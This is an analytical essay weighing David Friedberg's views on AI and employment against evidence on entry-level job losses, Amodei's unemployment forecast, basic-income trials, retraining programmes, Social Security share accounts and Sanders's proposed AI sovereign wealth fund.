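The most widely discussed evidence against Friedberg concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

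The 13% figure is a relative decline, and part of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work such as nursing assistance. It doesn't mean that 13% of young programmers lost their jobs. The economists compared jobs within the same firm at the same time, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain the result. They found the declines in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where people mostly use it to help with tasks. A revised version of the paper in November 2025 raised the estimate to 16%.

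Critics offer two main objections. The first comes from *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and colleagues, 2025), which looked at the whole American workforce and found no sign that AI had disrupted it. The mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers in their early twenties in jobs exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce.

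The other objection, which Edwards made in Platformer, is that the job market peaked about three months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022. When many people apply for each job, employers can ask for three years' experience where they once asked for none, and beginners lose out. She thinks the weak market could explain almost all of young people's difficulties, with AI explaining some of the difficulty for some of them. But a weak market doesn't fully account for the Stanford pattern, because it should hurt beginners in most occupations, and the decline was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI.

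Friedberg needs an explanation like hers, because if AI makes each hire more valuable, companies should want more beginners. In July he also described AI in business as "clunky" and slow to put together. If that is right, AI is unlikely to be why companies stopped hiring beginners as early as 2023.

A company can leave a vacancy open before it has a finished AI system. Newton cited research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that found employment in the most exposed sectors down by about 1% since late 2022, with workers under 25 hit hardest. The decline came from jobs that employers never created, not from layoffs. Looking for a department that has shut down, as Friedberg demands, would not reveal it.

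### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The All-In hosts debated the forecast that week. Palihapitiya said Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. Sacks thought nobody could know anything so specific, and suspected the forecast was a bid for headlines and government control of AI. Friedberg gave his argument about returns on capital, and added that people often use fear to gain power during a big change.

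Sacks also misstated Amodei's forecast as a claim that half of *all* white-collar jobs would disappear within two years, which is much bolder than what Amodei said and much easier to dismiss. Sacks's better point was that most jobs contain many different tasks. A salesperson talks to prospects, negotiates contracts and helps customers after the sale, so automating one of these tasks doesn't eliminate the job. This is a reason to expect slow change, but if ten salespeople each save a third of their time, the team may still shrink to seven.

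Amodei's window runs until May 2030, and by mid-2026 only its first year had passed. Unemployment was 4.0%, so the fastest version of his forecast was wrong. Reaching even 10% would take about ten million more unemployed people, or over fifty years of job losses at Goldman's estimated rate.

Job losses among young workers also look slower than Amodei forecast. Losing half of a group of jobs in five years at a steady pace means losing about 13% every year. The Stanford economists found a gap of that size after nearly three years, and only in the most exposed occupations. But Amodei was forecasting what much better AI would do, so he had no reason to expect a steady pace. If companies wait until a system is reliable enough and then adopt it quickly, early job losses will be small whether he is right or wrong, so small losses now can't refute his forecast or confirm Friedberg's.

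### The signal for action

Friedberg has said that falling wages together with rising unemployment would persuade him that the government needs to act. He deserves credit for naming a test, because much of his case would otherwise fit any outcome. The test is also sensible. Wages can fall for many reasons, and unemployment can rise because people are holding out for better pay, but if both happen at once, employers probably need fewer workers.

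The November figures show how hard the signal could be to read. Pay fell slightly after inflation, which meets half of the condition if he means real wages but not if he means nominal wages. Unemployment fell even though employers cut jobs, because people who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed. Average wages can also mislead, because they rise if companies stop hiring beginners, who earn the least.

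The more serious objection is that the signal may come too late. By the time both numbers have clearly moved and the government has finished revising them, many people will have been out of work for months. Sacks argued in May 2025 that giving the government more power before the harm appears would be a "power grab", and preparing for a disaster that never comes does cost money. But waiting is also risky. Edwards recalled that when 22.5 million people lost their jobs in spring 2020, they applied to an unemployment insurance system that was already broken, and Congress had to try to fix it while they waited.

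## What he would do for workers: basic income, retraining and share ownership

Universal basic income is the best-known proposal for supporting workers if AI displaced them on the scale of the 2020 job losses. Friedberg opposes it. On All-In in July 2024, when the hosts were discussing a large American trial of cash payments, he argued that a basic income would push up prices, that the government couldn't fund it for a whole country, and that people want to work.

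By August 2026 he sounded more resigned. On The Diary of a CEO he said that UBI in a hard transition would amount to socialism, which he expects and regrets. The word doesn't fit very well, because socialism usually means public ownership of businesses, and a basic income leaves them in private hands. In 1962 Milton Friedman proposed topping up low incomes with cash, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Friedberg may mean that people would depend on the state, which is a reasonable worry. But if he expects the payments anyway, it matters whether his objections to them are right.

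### The trial the hosts were discussing

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the trial in and around Dallas and Chicago. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. From November 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as the control group. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial's effects on work.

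Recipients cut their working hours by one to two a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Compared with the control group, recipients' labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,800 a year lower. The version available in July 2024 reported smaller effects, of 2 points and $1,500. For each dollar a household received, its income from other sources was about 29 cents lower, so its total income was still about 71 cents higher.

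Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Supporters of cash payments had hoped that people would use the security to hold out for better jobs, but the economists could rule out a wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients also became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. This fits poorly with Friedberg's view that people have a suppressed capacity to work for themselves. He could reply that the trial ended before AI made it cheap to start a company.

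The health results were disappointing too. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security that soon faded. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health didn't improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

The trial mostly supports Friedberg's claim that people want to work. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that 72% of recipients had a job by the end, compared with 74% of the control group. But the more people want to work, the less reason there is to fear that a basic income would stop them. His claim works better as a reply to the idea of a future in which nearly everyone lives contentedly on a monthly payment.

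Results from other American trials are mixed. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Many of those trials were small, so their results are noisy, and the paper looks separately at the four that paid at least 500 people.

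The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) is more positive, arguing from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for such payments, and its review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts. Without a control group, the effect of an economic recovery can look like an effect of the cash. In the OpenResearch trial, employment in the control group, whose members got only $50 a month, rose from 59% to 74% as the country recovered from the pandemic.

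Even a very good trial of this kind is a poor guide to a universal scheme. The recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so few could sensibly give up a career. They were also scattered among millions of people who got nothing, so their spending couldn't move local rents, and nobody's taxes went up to pay them. Vivalt and colleagues say that the economy-wide effects of a larger programme, which are the subject of Friedberg's other two objections, need further research.

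### Could the government pay for it?

The United States has about 265 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about 45% of federal spending in 2025.

The $3.2 trillion total makes the scheme look less affordable than it is, because most people would both pay for it and receive money from it. Suppose a flat extra income tax paid for the whole scheme. Americans report around $15 trillion of income on their tax returns, so the extra rate would be about 21 percentage points. Someone earning $57,000 would pay $12,000 more in tax and get $12,000 back. People earning less would gain, people earning more would lose, and the net transfer between them would be much less than $3.2 trillion.

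The tax would still weaken the incentive to work, because everyone, including the person who breaks even, would keep 21 cents less of each additional dollar earned. The OpenResearch recipients faced no such tax, so their modest cut in hours probably understates how much people would reduce their hours under a tax-funded scheme.

American taxes at all levels of government come to about a quarter of national output. A basic income of this size would raise that to a little over a third, slightly above the average for rich countries, so Friedberg's claim that "it can't be funded" is too strong. But those other countries get health care and pensions for the money, while Americans would spend the whole increase on the monthly payment. Friedberg's claim seems right as a judgement about what Congress would ever pass.

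His argument is also much weaker against payments only to people who need them. If ten million people lost their jobs, paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $120 billion a year, under 4% of what the universal scheme would cost. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, and some people would stay out of work to keep the money. The saving would disappear if AI took most people's jobs, since nearly everyone would then qualify. But Friedberg doesn't expect that, so the cheaper scheme is the relevant one under his forecast.

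### Would it raise prices?

Whether a basic income raises prices depends on where the money comes from. If the government taxes one person to pay another, total spending rises only to the extent that the second person spends more of the money than the first would have. Prices would rise for some things, especially those that poorer households buy, and fall for others. If the government creates the money instead, nobody has to cut back, and prices rise unless businesses can produce more.

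During the pandemic, the US government made payments without raising taxes to match. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2022 that government support may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Factories and ports were struggling at the time, so extra money was especially likely to raise prices.

The most careful measurement of how cash payments affect prices comes from rural Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 that the charity GiveDirectly made to more than 10,000 poor households. The charity chose at random which of 653 villages would receive money and concentrated the payments in some areas. Prices rose by about 0.1% on average. A large effect should have been obvious, because at their peak the payments exceeded 15% of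 a year's local output, and the money came from donors abroad rather than from taxes on the villagers.

The economists think that shops and mills had spare capacity and could serve more customers without raising prices. That may not hold in an American city. Traders can bring extra goods into a village from the next town, but nobody can quickly add flats in Boston, and landlords know when every tenant has another $1,000 a month. A single payment is also weak evidence for the effects of a monthly payment for life. Friedberg's worry is most convincing for housing and much less convincing for food or clothes.

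It also fits poorly with his forecast that AI will make most things much cheaper, because businesses in such an economy could meet much more demand before they had to raise prices.

### Learning another job

Friedberg says that employers train people as they grow, that schools should teach people how to create value for others, and that licensing rules keep people out of work they could do. He has said little, if anything, about public retraining programmes.

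His point about licences is a good one. More than a fifth of American workers hold one, and a laid-off clerk who wants to cut hair may need over a thousand hours of schooling first. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared people on either side of state borders where one state required a licence and the other didn't. They estimated that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27%. Some licensing rules protect the public, such as those for electricians, but a government could loosen the others at almost no cost.

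Relying on employers to retrain workers is harder to defend. A growing company trains the people it hires, but displaced workers first have to get hired, often in competition with younger applicants. Employers also have a reason to skimp on teaching skills that are useful everywhere, because a trained worker can take them to a rival.

Public retraining programmes may work better than their reputation suggests. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people in 1.9 million spells of federally funded job training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who had sought help but received only job-search assistance. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $900 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and $2,900 by 2022–2024. The later gain equals $11,600 a year, almost as much as the OpenResearch trial paid its recipients.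 The exposed group consisted largely of customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, one of the economists told the Harvard Gazette (2025).

Most of that gain came from moving into jobs less exposed to AI. The first version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that people who aimed for AI-intensive work got returns 29% lower than those who trained more generally. It estimated that between 25% and 40% of occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning that their workers earned more after moving to more AI-intensive jobs.

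The $2,900 may overstate the benefit of training, because people who sign up for a course may be more determined than people who don't, even if they look the same on paper. An earlier randomised evaluation of the federal programme, by Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), avoided that problem. It found that offering jobseekers money for training, on top of help from a counsellor, didn't clearly raise their earnings within 30 months, though many of those without the offer found training elsewhere.

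The other reason is timing. The first version of the Hyman study traced the positive returns to the most recent years, when employers badly needed staff. A course helps a lot when firms will hire anyone who finishes it, but they might not be hiring in a transition that makes retraining urgent.

Most workers exposed to AI could probably cope with losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) identifies 3.3 million American workers, or 2.5% of its sample, who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt if they lose their jobs. Most of them work in clerical and administrative support. Friedberg's advice about schools comes too late for these workers, but the group is small enough for a government to plan for.

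### Shares instead of payments

Friedberg would rather make people owners by turning Social Security, the federal pension system, into individual accounts that hold shares, including shares in AI companies. He would judge the country's success by how many people each year become able to live on their assets. His plan is a form of "predistribution", which means changing who owns things instead of taxing the owners afterwards. A panel on cash transfers discussed the same approach at an October 2025 event, transcribed as *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*.

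The reasoning behind share ownership is sound. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a worker who owns shares gets some of it back. But the richest 10% of American households now own close to 90% of household-held shares, so most people would get very little back.

Friedberg's concern that basic income discourages work also applies to share ownership. Someone who receives $1,000 a month in dividends has the same reason to work less as someone who receives it from the government, yet Friedberg counts the dividend recipient as a success and worries about the other. He could fairly reply that people can sell an account they own or leave it to a child, while a future Congress can cancel a government payment.

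The harder problem is getting from one system to the other. Social Security pays this year's pensioners mostly from this year's payroll taxes. Past surpluses went into trust funds, which held about $2.7 trillion at the end of 2024, all in government bonds. If that money were put into shares instead, it would still cover less than two years of benefits, which total about $1.5 trillion a year. Divided among roughly 185 million workers, it comes to about $15,000 each, and a worker who withdrew 4% a year would get $600 annually.

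Accounts large enough to be useful would therefore need money from the payroll tax itself, and the government would have to replace that money to pay current retirees. President George W. Bush faced this problem in 2005, when he proposed diverting only part of the tax, and Congress never voted on his plan.

Friedberg would also tax capital gains, the profit from selling assets, at the same rates as wages. The top federal rate is now 23.8% on gains from shares held for more than a year and 37% on wages. He deserves some credit for this, since it would cost him and his co-hosts a good deal. But it might not raise much revenue, because investors can delay selling, and their heirs owe no tax on gains made before they inherit. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that raising the top rate to 39.6% would reduce revenue by $33 billion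 over ten years, but would increase it by $113 billion if Congress also ended the exemption for heirs.

He opposes a wealth tax, which would apply to what people own whether or not they sell it. This conflicts with the other prominent plan for spreading ownership of AI.

### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026, within days of Friedberg's remark that there is no job loss with AI. His press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* explains that they would pay in shares. According to Broadband Breakfast, the tax would apply to companies engaged in AI with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts. If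 a company also has other businesses, the public would get a stake only in the AI business.

Sanders and Friedberg both think ordinary people should own part of the AI companies and live partly on the proceeds, but they disagree about who should pay for the shares and who should control them. Under Friedberg's plan, workers buy the shares with their own contributions, and each worker has an account. Sanders would take the shares from their current owners. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Friedberg's word "socialism" would fit Sanders's plan better than it fits a monthly payment.

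Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would give everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, shared among about 340 million people. But that's $1,000 a year, a twelfth of what the OpenResearch trial paid. The $7 trillion figure also depends on the companies keeping their value after losing half their stock to a fund that could overrule management. Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if their value fell. He's right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the dividend would still shrink.

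### Someone who loses a job at 40

An office clerk might earn $60,000, have no savings and lose the job at 40. The payroll tax on that salary, counting the employer's half, is 12.4%, or $7,440 a year. The table is based on the generous assumptions that all of this money had gone into shares that grew by 5% a year after inflation, and that the owner can withdraw 4% of the total each year.

| Years of contributions | Value of the account | Yearly income from it |
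|---|---|---|
| 5 | $41,000 | $1,600 |
| 18 (from age 22 to 40) | $209,000 | $8,400 |
| 40 (a full career) | $899,000 | $36,000 |

The idea works very well over a full career, but a clerk who is 40 today has no account. If the reform began tomorrow and the job disappeared in five years, the account would provide about $137 a month. The clerk could draw that money only if early withdrawals were allowed, and they would leave less for old age. If the layoff came in a slump, the clerk would also be selling shares at a low price. American shares lost more than a third of their value in 2008, as unemployment rose.

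Sanders's dividend would start sooner, but $1,000 a year wouldn't cover one month's rent in many cities. Neither plan would replace a wage during the transition. Friedberg's accounts would mainly benefit people who are now at school. The government has already started a similar program for babies under a 2025 law, which puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up.

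Wage insurance would suit the clerk better, and it's surprising that Friedberg hasn't given it more attention. When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, it covers part of the difference in pay, so the money goes only to people who are working. The United States tried it for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The clerk wouldn't have qualified, because the programme was only for people aged 50 and over.
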